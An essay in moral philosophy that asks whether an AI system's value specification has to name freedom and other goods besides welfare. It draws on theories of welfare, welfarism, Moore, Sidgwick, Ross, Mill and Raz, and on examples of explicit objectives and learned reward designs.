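# Whether an AI's value specification must name freedom and other non-welfare goods, or can reduce them to welfare

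## The question, and what is meant by welfare, freedom and a value specification

A value specification is whatever sets an AI system's aim. It can be a mathematical objective, a reward that a model has learned from people's judgments, or a document of principles that developers use in training. One natural thing to include is welfare, or well-being, which means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether everything good reduces to welfare or whether other goods, including freedom, count separately. For someone who writes or trains an objective, the practical question is whether naming welfare is enough or whether freedom needs a term, clause or constraint of its own.

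Two people, Ruth and Vera, have lives that are equally happy from beginning to end. Ruth made her own choices. She left law for carpentry, moved to the coast against her family's advice and married late. Vera is also a carpenter on the coast who married late, but a planner arranged her life. The planner knew her tastes very well, and made sure that the workshop had a vacancy, that no rival offer reached her and that the right neighbour moved in next door. It didn't lie to her or change her tastes. Vera knows roughly how her life came about and doesn't mind. At each point she had only one option, and it was the one she would have picked. Can an objective that counts only welfare prefer Ruth's life to Vera's?

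Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, describes someone much like Vera, a person who has few or no significant options but by luck leads the kind of life she wants. Wall uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to grant that such a person may have counterfactual freedom: she gets what she would choose if she had the choice, and gets it because she would choose it. But she lacks control over whether she gets it.

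The case holds happiness equal. Whether the two women are also equally well off depends on what welfare is.

### Final value, and good for someone

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking why it is good to help people in need. Someone may answer that it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs is good because it pleases them. The questions end when the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has final value. One thing can have both kinds of value. Many philosophers write "intrinsic" where "final" would be clearer, since a thing's value for its own sake may depend on more than the thing itself. Christine Korsgaard pointed out in 1983 that an enamelled frying pan,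 for example, might be good for its own sake because of its role in our lives. William Frankena's long list of things with final value includes freedom, along with pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty.

Being good for someone is different from being good simpliciter, that is, good as such. If John is a villain, one can admit that his health is good for him and still think it bad, all told, that he is healthy. Calling something good for a person is usually a claim about that person's welfare, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* notes. Philosophers still disagree about whether final value is a matter of one kind of goodness, the other, or both, and Abma surveys the dispute in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*.

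### Theories of welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, distinguishes it from happiness in the psychologist's sense, moral virtue, meaning, and whatever makes a life enviable. Welfare differs from virtue because wicked people can flourish, and from enviability because people also envy lives for other reasons. Something that causes welfare, as money may, also differs from a constituent of welfare, which makes a life go better by being part of what welfare is. Theories of welfare are mostly theories about what its constituents are.

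The standard division of theories of welfare into three families comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* lists many later writers who adopted it, then argues for a broader classification.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham counted only the length and intensity of the experiences, so on his view Ruth and Vera have equal welfare. John Stuart Mill also ranked some pleasures above others by their quality, but that would make the two women's welfare differ only if their pleasures differed in kind.

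Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, so freedom is part of a person's welfare only if she wants it. If Ruth wants to run her own life and Vera doesn't care about running hers, lacking that freedom is in itself a loss only for Ruth. Simple versions of the theory have trouble with people who know little about the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a young monk, in training since early childhood, who may stay or go to work outside as a cook or a gardener. He has no conception of the other two lives, so he stays, though one of them might have been better for him. Many desire theorists therefore turn to what a person would want if fully informed. *Well-Being* adds that she must actually have a desire for its satisfaction to benefit her. If full information would make Vera want to choose for herself, but she doesn't want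 to now, then giving her the choices now does not benefit her on this view.

Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples. Lists differ, and some writers, including James Griffin, put autonomy on theirs. Critics find it elitist to call something good for people who neither enjoy nor want it. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the listed items benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. A hybrid theorist could put autonomy on the list and still conclude that Vera, who is indifferent to it, misses little.

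Raibley discusses a further theory, based on values, that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three families. On this theory, a person benefits when she knowingly realises something she values through her own activity, and a wish that comes true without her doing anything adds nothing. The theory favours Ruth, though perhaps by less than one would expect, because Vera still does the carpentry and keeps up the marriage. She loses out only in the parts of life that the planner took over, such as finding the work, and only if she valued them.

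It matters for an AI objective whether welfare includes freedom. Thin welfare excludes freedom; the obvious example is welfare as pleasure alone. Thick welfare has freedom or autonomy as a constituent. A theory that lists knowledge, friendship, beauty and achievement but not autonomy is still thin in this sense. Desire theories can be thin or thick, depending on whether the person wants freedom. A developer can also decline to pick a theory. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, describes hedonic, desire-based, objective list and perfectionist accounts (a perfectionist ties welfare to the excellent exercise of human capacities) but does not choose among them, on the ground that virtue, goals, satisfaction and happiness affect one another. An instruction to promote flourishing in that broad sense leaves open how much freedom the system will take it to include.

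### Welfarism

A theory of welfare is about what is good for people. Welfarism is the view that, when it comes to what is good simpliciter, only welfare is good for its own sake. In *Welfarism*, Bramble formulates it as the view that which of two possible worlds is better depends entirely on how individuals fare in them. Utilitarianism combines welfarism with consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on its contribution to the value of the world.

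Pure welfarists look only at levels of welfare, so they hold that if everyone fares exactly as well in one world as in another, neither world is better. Combined with hedonism, this view implies that Ruth and Vera in the opening case have equally good lives, because they are equally happy and therefore equally well off. Any objective that is a function of welfare levels alone then gives both lives the same score. If welfare instead consists of a list of goods that includes autonomy, equal happiness no longer guarantees that Ruth and Vera are equally well off.

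Impure welfarists also count facts about welfare other than its level, such as what kind it is, whether people deserve it and how evenly they share it. They can hold that malicious pleasure benefits the person who feels it without making the world any better. Someone might extend this to Ruth and Vera by holding that happiness counts for more when it comes through a person's own choices. That would rank Ruth's life higher even if she and Vera had equal welfare, but it comes close to naming freedom under another heading.

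### Three claims that go by the name of reduction

People who think that freedom "reduces to" welfare may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that freedom is only a means to welfare (the means claim). People who choose for themselves tend to choose what suits them, and they may enjoy choosing, but on this view freedom has no value apart from these effects. The opening case cancels the effects by stipulation, so anyone who accepts the means claim has no reason to prefer Ruth's life.

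Or they may mean that freedom is a constituent of welfare. Wall assumes this about autonomy. On his assumption, autonomy makes a person's life go better in one respect whether or not she cares about it, but as a constituent of welfare it has no value where it does nothing for her interests. If freedom is a constituent of welfare, Ruth's life is better than Vera's with respect to freedom because Ruth is better off in that respect. Freedom then has final value as part of what is good for her.

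The identity claim, which does not mention freedom, is that being good just is being good for someone, so nothing has value beyond welfare. It is compatible with either of the other two claims. One can also accept the constituent claim and reject the identity claim, for example by holding that autonomy benefits people and that beauty is good even if it benefits nobody.

On the means claim, a specification can aim at welfare without naming freedom, and the AI needs only true beliefs about when freedom helps. The constituent claim requires a measure of welfare that counts freedom, so a developer who uses a happiness survey as the measure leaves freedom out. The identity claim alone doesn't settle whether the specification can omit freedom or how it should measure welfare.

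### Option freedom and autonomy

"Freedom" can mean option freedom, which is having several courses of action open to one, or autonomy, which is directing one's own life by values that are one's own. A driver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) has option freedom but little autonomy. She turns left, then right, and nobody forces or blocks her. But she isn't in control, because she is addicted to cigarettes and racing to the tobacco shop before it closes, even though the detour will probably make her miss a train to an appointment she cares about. The encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires behind the act.

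Neither is the same as contentment. A perfectly contented slave can do everything she wants to do, but she is still not free. Theorists who understand freedom as open options therefore tend to define it by what a person *might* want to do, so that she cannot become freer just by wanting less.

Vera's planner took away her option freedom by closing off her other options, and she lost much of her say in how her life went. A different planner could leave every option open but shape her tastes until she reliably chose the intended one, which would leave her with option freedom but little autonomy. Or suppose that Vera, at twenty and with a clear head, had hired the planner herself. Wall distinguishes an autonomous life, in which a person goes on making her own decisions, from a life that she autonomously chose, which may contain no further decisions. Wall adopts the first conception because a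 person who hands over all her decisions loses her later autonomy, though this conception has to allow for ordinary binding commitments such as marriage.

More options do not always mean more autonomy. Some options tempt people to do what they had resolved not to do, and Wall argues that a smaller set without them can serve a person better. Pettit (2003), in *Agency-Freedom and Option-Freedom*, makes a related distinction between the freedom of options and the freedom of agents, and attributes many disagreements about social freedom to writers using the same name for different topics.

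### The forms of a value specification

A specification names a good when it gives that good its own term, clause or constraint, instead of leaving it to follow from another aim. How it does this depends on the specification's form.

An explicit objective is a formula. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes one whose whole content is human power, a person's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It builds up in layers:

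- C, a person's capability to attain one particular goal from the present state s of the world;
- I, her individual power, which aggregates C over the goals she might have;
- P, the present power of everyone, which aggregates I over people;
- T, which aggregates P over all later moments of one possible future;
- L(s), which aggregates T over the possible futures that start from s.

The robot tends to steer towards states with a larger L. It has no knowledge or beliefs about which goals people actually have, so the formula measures what people could do, much as the theorists of open options recommend. The formula has no term for welfare. A welfare-only objective of the same shape would replace I with a measure of how well each life is going, and freedom could then affect L only by changing that measure. A designer can also name a good as a constraint. For example, many people think that a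 doctor must respect a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment is in the patient's best interests. A rule requiring this would limit how a system may promote welfare without adding anything to the sum.

With a learned reward, nobody writes the aim down. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers first train a model to predict text. People then compare pairs of its outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to build a second model that gives any output a single score. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that score well. If the raters tended to prefer answers that left decisions to the user, the score may reflect some regard for freedom, but no part of it is labelled as freedom. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) object that preference-based training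 in general makes it hard to know which considerations the reward favours, and that changing the priorities generally means collecting new judgments.

Naming a good seems easiest in written principles, where a developer can simply write "respect autonomy". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses that phrase as an example of how abstract such principles often are, and warns that people's agreement with them may not express considered values. *Institutional AI* (2026) objects that when developers use principles in reinforcement learning, a preference model still collapses them into one score per response. A good can therefore be named in the document without being represented separately in the reward.

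Gaebler and colleagues tried to close this gap. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored items, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward for a response is a weighted sum, w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each s is a language model's score for the response on one item and each w is that item's weight. Naming freedom in such a reward means giving it its own score and weight. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the models they trained became more helpful but also more harmful. They wanted the items to cover a wide range of behaviours because changing one weight may shift behaviours that have no item, in ways nobody controls.

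If a developer names only welfare in an AI's value specification, then under any theory of welfare, freedom may still matter as a means to it. Whether freedom is also part of welfare depends on the theory.

| Theory of welfare | Does "promote welfare" already contain freedom? | Ruth compared with Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No | Equally well off |
| Desire satisfaction | Only as far as the person wants it | Equally well off, unless one of them wants to choose for herself |
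| Objective list without autonomy | No | Equally well off, if the listed goods are equal |
| Objective list with autonomy | Yes for autonomy; for open options, only as far as autonomy requires them | Ruth is better off in that respect |
| Hybrid list with autonomy | Only where the person also wants or enjoys it | Ruth is better off if she wants or enjoys running her own life |
| Values-based theory | In part: the person's own activity counts, open options only if she values them | Ruth is better off in whatever she values that the planner did for Vera |

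## Can goodness be reduced to welfare? The arguments from value theory

People who say that goodness is nothing over and above welfare may be answering either of two questions. The first is what goodness is, and whether it can be analysed in other terms, as being a vixen can be analysed as being a fox and being female. The second is which things are good, and whether welfare is the only one. Welfarism is an answer to the second question. Philosophers on both sides have hoped to settle the second question by answering the first, but this mostly doesn't work.

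### What goodness is, and which things are good

In the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, G. E. Moore distinguishes "good", an adjective, from "the good", which is everything the adjective truly applies to. Moore thought that nobody could define "good". He compared it to yellow. Physicists can say which vibrations of light go with yellow, but those vibrations are not what people mean when they call a lemon yellow. He thought "the good" could be defined, and he saw no obstacle in principle to discovering that it consists of one thing alone.

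Philosophers call his main argument the open question argument. Moore tries it on the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire, which he considers one of the more plausible definitions:

1. Suppose that "good" means "what we desire to desire".
2. Then anyone who asks whether it is good to desire to desire A is only asking whether the desire to desire A is one of the things we desire to desire.
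3. But nobody who asks the first question has anything so complicated in mind. It is as easy to understand as "Is A good?", and one can seriously doubt the answer.
4. So "good" does not mean "what we desire to desire".
5. Any other definition fails in the same way. Since people plainly do understand the question "Is this good?", the word is not meaningless either, and it must stand for something simple.

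Moore's argument also applies to welfare. Suppose a torturer enjoys his work. We can grant that the enjoyment adds to his welfare and still wonder whether it is good. If "good" meant "adding to someone's welfare", we would be wondering about something we had already granted. So if Moore is right, the two expressions differ in meaning.

Step 5 is a large generalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a successful argument against purely descriptive definitions would leave room for evaluative ones, such as the proposal that a thing is good if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. The more damaging reply is that two terms can pick out the same property without meaning the same thing. Before chemists worked out the composition of water, a person could know what "water" meant and still wonder whether it was a compound of hydrogen and oxygen, though it was H₂O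 all along. Goodness might likewise be the same property as adding to welfare, even though the question whether welfare is good stays open for everyone who understands the words.

Some philosophers have returned to the definition Moore attacked. Pigden, in *Desiring to Desire*, recalls that David Lewis introduced a 1989 lecture on value by joking, "I am the person Moore warned you against." Lewis held that values are what we would be disposed to desire to desire under ideal conditions, and that a correct analysis need not be obvious.

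The water reply shows that goodness could still be identical to welfare, but it gives no reason to believe that it is. Chemists established that water is H₂O by showing that H₂O accounts for what water does. Someone who identifies goodness with welfare needs evidence too, and it is hard to see what that could be except that things turn out to be good when, and only when, they add to welfare, which is welfarism or something close to it. The identity would imply welfarism if it were true, but one has to defend welfarism case by case before claiming the identity. Moore makes a similar complaint about Jeremy Bentham, who on Moore's reading defined "right" as "conducive to the general happiness" and then, with only that definition as support, offered it as a principle that the general happiness is the right end of action. Moore adds that Bentham's principle may still be true.

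Henry Sidgwick's work is the best evidence that the two questions are separate. In *Methods of Ethics*, he held that the notion common to "ought" and "right" is too elementary for any formal definition. Moore credited him with seeing that *good* is indefinable, which isn't quite accurate, because Sidgwick explains ultimate good as what a rational being should desire with an equal concern for all existence. But that explanation still relies on the notion he thought indefinable. He also saw that if a hedonist means "pleasure is the ultimate good" as more than a tautology, the two terms must differ in meaning, even if they apply to the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes Moore's account of goodness as close to Sidgwick's.

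Sidgwick and Moore disagreed about which things are good. Sidgwick could see no value in bodily processes considered merely as movements of matter, or in life as such, since a life of pain is not worth prolonging for its own sake. He also saw none in virtuous activity considered apart from how it feels, because few modern people would say that the hours a martyr spends under torture are desirable in themselves. That left only desirable consciousness, which he identified with happiness. Moore held nearly the same view of what goodness is but thought that many things are good. One can also accept a long list of goods while holding that goodness can be analysed. If Lewis's analysis of value is right, and people on reflection desire to desire truth and beauty, then truth and beauty are values. Whether goodness can be analysed therefore doesn't settle whether freedom belongs on the list of goods.

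### Good, and good for someone

Moore thought "good for me" a confused expression. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia*, he argues that a good thing can belong to me, or my having it can, but never its goodness. If it is good that I have something, then that is simply good, and everyone has as much reason to aim at my having it as I do. He considers four things people might mean by calling something an end for one particular person: that only he will have it, that it is the only thing he ought to aim at, that he wants it or believes it to be good, or that it is fitting for him to care about what is exclusively his. Moore could not find a private kind of goodness in any of these. His target was egoism, understood as the view that each person's happiness is the sole good, which would imply that many different things are each the only good thing there is.

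The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that egoists can escape the contradiction by rejecting Moore's account of "good for", and that this account was unpromising anyway. Sidgwick had a better account. He suggested that my ultimate good is what I should desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I considered only my own existence. On that account, a thing can be good for me without everyone else having the same reason to pursue it. Moore can't accept this because it analyses "good" in terms of desire and reason. His charge of confusion therefore depends on the claim that good is indefinable, which the open question argument supports only weakly.

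Others accept the idea of "good for" but doubt the idea of good simpliciter. Philippa Foot suggested that when people call something simply good, they mean that it is good for someone they don't mention. Richard Kraut holds that nothing can be good without being good for someone. If either is right, a value specification that covers everything good for anyone leaves out nothing good. Freedom would then need its own term only if the specification's account of welfare omitted it, as a thin account does.

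Judith Jarvis Thomson's position is different, although writers often group it with theirs. Thomson holds that whatever is good is good in some way: good as a toaster, good to eat, good for a person. On this view, "promote the good" is an unfinished instruction, and "promote what is good for people" is only one way to finish it. The view gives no special reason for a specification to name only welfare. A writer who leaves out other kinds of goodness needs an argument about what matters, because the grammar of "good" doesn't justify the omission.

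In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, Tucker (2017) defends Moore against Thomson, who takes Moore to believe that all good things share a single property, so that a good tennis player is someone who is good and also a tennis player. Tucker agrees that there is no such property, and argues that it would be useless anyway because everything would have it. Something that was good in no respect would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some respect, and so would be good in one respect after all. There would then be no point in trying to produce more generic goodness. He defends Moore by pointing out that, in a preface drafted for a second edition, Moore wrote that "good" stands for several predicates, and that he was concerned with the one that depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature. This seems right as a reading of Moore, but it doesn't help anyone who cannot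 make sense of that predicate either.

Thomas Hurka takes the opposite side from Foot and Kraut. Hurka (2020), in *Against ‘Good For’/‘Well-Being’, for ‘Simply Good’*, argues that "good for" does no useful work unless it is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good". Ordinary usage, he points out, is a jumble. Regular oil changes are good for a car. A tax cut is good for the rich if it gives them money, and someone who says so may not be praising it. "Pleasure is good for you" would strike most people as a remark about blood pressure. None of this shows that philosophers can't introduce a stricter concept, so Hurka asks what such a concept would add, and compares two lines of reasoning. The longer one runs:

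- We ought to promote what is simply good.
- Only what is good for individuals is simply good.
- Only pleasure is good for individuals.
- So we ought to promote only pleasure.

The shorter argument replaces the two middle steps with a single claim, that only pleasure is simply good. Both arguments reach the same conclusion about what to do, and Hurka finds that going through "good for" adds nothing distinctive.

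A welfarist can reply that the detour helps people who haven't made up their minds about the third step. Someone may be sure that only welfare matters but unsure whether welfare is pleasure, satisfied desire or a list of goods. Hurka could translate that conviction as the claim that nothing is good unless it is a state of some individual. But if it is good that a criminal suffers a deserved punishment, this claim makes the punishment part of his welfare, which welfarists don't accept. Hurka suggests adding a condition, such as that the state must be good because the person enjoys it or wants it. That excludes punishment, but it also excludes knowledge that a person neither enjoys nor wants, and objective list theorists think such knowledge can benefit people. So the idea of benefit may include something that neither translation captures.

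If Hurka is right, though, the writer of a specification has less to decide than it seemed. "Welfare" would be a label for certain good things in people's lives, and the writer would have to say which ones. Whether autonomy is part of welfare or a separate good in people's lives would be mostly a question of classification, and a specification that left it out would omit something good either way.

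### Goods that benefit nobody

Welfarism is false if even one thing is good without making anyone better off. Sidgwick had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature unless someone might contemplate it. Moore disagreed in *Hedonism*. He asks the reader to imagine one world containing the most admirable things on earth, such as mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, and another that is just a heap of filth. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could. Moore asks whether it isn't still better for the beautiful world to exist. If so, he argues, the existence of beauty makes any world better, even if enjoying it adds more.

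One reply is that nobody can imagine the two worlds without, in a way, looking at them. Moore even tells readers to fill the first with what they most admire, so their preference may only reflect their reaction to what they imagine. This is a reason to be suspicious of the preference, but it doesn't refute Moore's argument, because people can think about unseen things without supposing that someone sees them. A welfarist can also choose the beautiful world and deny that it is better. If nothing else is at stake, the choice sacrifices nothing, and a mere liking for beauty is enough to break the tie. Moore made the much stronger claim that in such a case we would have a positive duty to make the world more beautiful.

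Moore didn't hold firmly to the view that unseen beauty has value in itself. In the last chapter of *Principia* he called its value negligible beside that of the consciousness of beauty, and by 1912, in his *Ethics*, he thought that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling. The example is still a fair test of strict welfarism, because a negligible value is not zero. But a specification that ignored unseen beauty would lose very little on Moore's own estimate. The example also can't be extended to freedom, since a world without minds has nobody in it to be free.

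In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two states of the universe that hold equal amounts of pleasure. In one, everyone's actions and dispositions are thoroughly virtuous, and in the other they are highly vicious. Ross thought the first was plainly better. He expected hedonists to object that the comparison is artificial, since virtuous people would make one another happier. He replied that much pleasure and pain does not depend on how people act, so one can suppose that the virtuous population suffers just enough extra disease to make the totals equal.

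The comparison is awkward for hedonists, but not for welfarists who think that virtue is part of a good life. These welfarists can say that the people in the first world are better off, although they have no more pleasure. The same is true of a comparison by Moore, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He found it absurd to prefer a world with nothing but pleasure to one with only slightly less pleasure that also had knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. A welfarist who counts knowledge and love as parts of welfare can agree with him. A test of welfarism itself has to compare worlds with equal welfare, not just equal pleasure.

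Ross's second pair of worlds comes closer to this. Both contain the same total amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain, but in one the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. Ross thought the first was better, and concluded that the distribution of happiness according to merit is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work described justice as a good that lies in relations between individuals, not in any one individual, which implies that it need not benefit anyone.

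Counting virtue as part of welfare doesn't help here. Suppose each world contains one virtuous and one vicious person. Happiness adds 5 to a person's welfare and virtue adds 2, while misery and vice subtract the same amounts. If the virtuous person is the happy one, the two levels of welfare are 7 and −7. If the vicious person is the happy one, they are −3 and 3. Both totals are zero, so a welfarist who looks only at totals must call the worlds equally good. One who also cares about equality must prefer the world in which the vicious person is happy, because its levels are closer together. That is the opposite of Ross's verdict. A welfarist could say that happiness benefits virtuous people more than vicious ones, but many vicious people seem to benefit just as much. Impure welfarists can reach Ross's verdict by counting desert, but that effectively adds a term for justice. The remaining option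 is to deny that the vicious deserve any less happiness, and many non-welfarists would do that too.

Sidgwick's defence of welfarism doesn't depend on particular cases. He first states his opponents' case fairly. A man may prefer knowing the truth to half-relying on comforting fictions, Sidgwick writes, even if he thinks that knowing it will be more painful and expects no pleasure from it later. If he then discovers that what he took for truth was false, he will regard his preference as mistaken. The discovery couldn't have this effect if he had only been choosing between two states of mind, because each was just as he took it to be. He wanted a relation between his mind and the world. Sidgwick says much the same of people who prefer virtue, beauty or freedom to pleasure.

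Sidgwick replies that such preferences don't survive reflection. He claims that when people consider the matter calmly, they can justify the importance of these objects only by the happiness they bring. He adds that people ordinarily praise them roughly in proportion to that happiness. Knowledge impresses people most once it has proved fruitful, and when someone challenges a branch of research, as critics of vivisection did in his day, both sides argue about its usefulness. If cultivating virtue turned into a fanaticism that made everyone miserable, most people would think it had gone too far.

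Sidgwick also explains why the preferences exist. People who aim only at their own happiness tend to miss it, since many of the best pleasures come only to those who care about something else. So people benefit from pursuing truth or beauty for its own sake even if happiness is all that finally matters. This is a better argument than the appeal to a cool hour. If people would come to value knowledge for its own sake whether or not it had final value, then the fact that they do is weak evidence that it has. But that fact is equally weak evidence that knowledge has no final value, and a useful belief can also be true. Sidgwick admits that he can't make the appeal to common sense completely cogent, because several cultivated people habitually judge knowledge and art to be ends apart from the pleasure they give.

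### Value pluralism and Frankena's list

Value pluralists hold that several different things have final value. Tucker argues that philosophers confuse two views called value pluralism. On the weaker view, many things are good, but they may all be good in the same sense, as Moore thought. On the stronger view, there are many kinds of value. The weaker view makes it easier to see how to weigh goods against each other, because they all contribute amounts of one thing. The cases above support the weaker view at most, because even if justice is good as well as happiness, it doesn't follow that the two are good in different senses.

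Sidgwick argued that pluralists who call truth, beauty and freedom good must also give a principle for comparing these goods with each other and with happiness, since people have to decide how much pain an increase in knowledge is worth. He had looked for such a principle and found none that deserved serious consideration, and this was one of his main reasons for settling on happiness. Ross gave a partial answer. Besides justice, he recognised virtue, knowledge and pleasure as goods, and he thought it likely that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. This ranking is definite, but few people would want to live by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought knowledge was better than pleasure only so far as it fulfils a desire for knowledge, not as a mere condition of the intellect.

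Sidgwick's demand is serious for anyone who has to write down an objective, because a specification that names two goods has to settle what happens when they conflict. It gives much weaker support to the claim that there is only one good. A person can be sure that health and friendship both matter without having a formula for trading one against the other. The convenience of reducing everything good to a single quantity is no evidence that such a reduction is correct. Hedonism also has difficulties with weighing, such as how to compare an hour of mild contentment with a minute of delight.

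Pluralists often start from the list that William Frankena drew up in 1973. It is very long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in full, and apart from freedom it includes:

- being alive, conscious and active, with good health and strength;
- happiness, contentment, and pleasures of all or some kinds;
- truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom;
- beauty and proportion in the things people contemplate, and the experience of them;
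- virtue, love, friendship and cooperation;
- a just distribution of goods and evils;
- harmony in one's own life, achievement, power and self-expression;
- peace, security, adventure, novelty and a good reputation.

Frankena left out communion with God because he thought "knowledge" and "love" already covered it. The encyclopedia points to another gap, the value many people now see in wilderness and animal species.

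The list includes almost every answer philosophers have given, so it is a good inventory of candidates, but inclusion doesn't establish that a candidate has final value. Peace and security, for example, are easy to explain as means to other things. The items may not be separate goods either. The list includes no weights, and someone who weighted every item equally would count some of the same things two or three times, because truth, knowledge and understanding overlap a good deal.

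The length of the list is not evidence against welfarism. Health, friendship, achievement, self-expression and most of the other items could make a person's own life go better, so a welfarist with a broad theory of welfare could accept nearly all of them. The few exceptions are justice in distribution, beauty considered apart from anyone's experience of it, and perhaps truth that nobody knows. Hedonists have far more to explain, because they must show that the value of every item except pleasure depends entirely on how it makes people feel, and a single exception would refute them.

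Moore proposed testing whether something has final value by imagining it in complete isolation and asking whether its existence would still be good. This works fairly well for a pleasure or a beautiful landscape. It is hard to apply to love, cooperation, just distribution or freedom, because these can exist only among people who stand in certain relations to one another. To test such a good, one has to compare whole lives or societies that differ, as far as possible, only in that good.

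## Is freedom good beyond the welfare it brings? The arguments of political and moral philosophy

To find out whether freedom has value apart from welfare, we have to compare lives that differ in little besides freedom, as in the three cases below.

- **Ruth**, who left law for carpentry, could still go back to the law. She never would. Her brother, who works at the register of lawyers and likes having her on the coast, quietly deletes her name, and she never finds out.
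- **Vera** has a planner who now knows better than she does what would be good for her. If a well-paid job in the city were on offer, she would take it and be miserable for years. The planner knows this and makes sure that the offer never reaches her.
- **Tomas** grew up wanting to be a ship's engineer. There was no way out of his village, and by forty he had stopped looking for one. He likes his life and says, truthfully, that he doesn't miss anything.

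Philosophers have valued freedom as a means to welfare, as a part of welfare, as a separate good, and as a claim that other people must respect. Someone can hold several of these views at once, but the views differ on what Ruth, Vera and Tomas have lost.

### Freedom as a means

The best-known argument that freedom serves welfare comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). In the fourth chapter it runs roughly as follows:

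1. Each adult cares about their own well-being far more than almost anyone else does.
2. Even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.
3. So when others overrule a person in matters that concern only that person, they have to rely on general presumptions. These may be false, and even true ones may not fit the case.
4. So interference will probably do harm, and people's lives go better if others leave them free in such matters.

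Mill had in mind majorities that banned alcohol or Sunday amusements. The argument is good against them, because a majority knows very little about what any particular person gets out of a Sunday excursion.

The argument fails at step 2 in Vera's case, because the planner knows how she would feel in the city and she doesn't. Vera may still care more about her life than the planner does, as step 1 requires, but caring about it doesn't tell her what the job would be like. Step 3 then doesn't follow, because the planner isn't relying on general presumptions. Mill could reply that people who think they know better are usually wrong, so a general rule against interference does more good than judging case by case. That gives us reason to doubt that any actual planner is like Vera's, but it isn't an objection to a planner who really does know better.

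One of Mill's comparisons has the same weakness. He writes that a man can't get a coat that fits unless someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that fitting him with a life is no easier. This is a good argument against giving everyone the same life, but not against Vera's planner, who knows what kind of life would suit her.

Some of Mill's case survives, mostly from the third chapter. He grants there that a person might be "guided in some good path" without using his own judgment, but asks what "his comparative worth as a human being" would be. Mill argues that people exercise judgment and self-control only in making choices, and that these powers grow with use. Vera has had little practice. If such powers are good only because they help people to live well, she can do without them unless the planner leaves. If they are good in themselves, then Mill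 is no longer treating freedom only as a means. He probably never meant to treat it only that way, since the chapter's title calls individuality one of the elements of well-being and he complains that few people see any "intrinsic worth" in it. He also says that a sensible person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", which is true however much anyone else knows.

Mill's argument about "experiments of living" also survives, though it treats freedom as a means. Someone has to try new ways of living before anyone can learn whether they are worth adopting. A planner who picks the best life for Vera from those already known won't discover a better one. Friedrich Hayek later made a similar point about progress, and thought he gained most from freedom through other people's use of it. This gives Vera's neighbours a reason to want her to be free, but it doesn't show that she has lost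 anything herself. Mill also admits that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice.

On this view Ruth has lost nothing. Real people can seldom be sure that they will never want an option, so it makes sense to keep some in reserve, but Ruth would never have used hers. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin went further and denied that extra options are always worth having. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* explains the usual assumption that an added option can't leave anyone worse off, because nobody has to take it. One of Dworkin's counterexamples is prenatal testing. Before such tests and legal abortion, having a child with Down's syndrome was something that happened to parents, but now it is more a matter of choice. Parents who would never have considered ending the pregnancy may find that others expect them to justify having the child, so the option can leave them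 worse off. This example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that freedom is always useful, but it doesn't show that freedom has no value of its own, since something valuable in itself can still have bad effects.

Tomas is a harder case for Mill. *On Liberty* describes people who have conformed for so long that they have "no nature to follow" and can no longer feel strong wishes or pleasures of their own. If Tomas is like that, he is missing some happiness. But whether he is like that is an empirical question, and he may be as happy as any ship's engineer.

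### Freedom as a part of welfare

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz described autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. For Raz, autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. To show why the range of options matters, he imagined a man who has fallen into a pit and can't get out. The man has enough food, and after a while he doesn't suffer. He can choose whether to eat now or a little later, and whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices shapes his life.

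Raz's argument for counting autonomy as part of a good life depends on what life is like in modern societies. People there are expected to choose their work, their friends and whom to marry, and much of the value of these things depends on willing commitment. Raz thought that people in such a society can prosper only if they are autonomous, but he didn't claim that this holds in every society.

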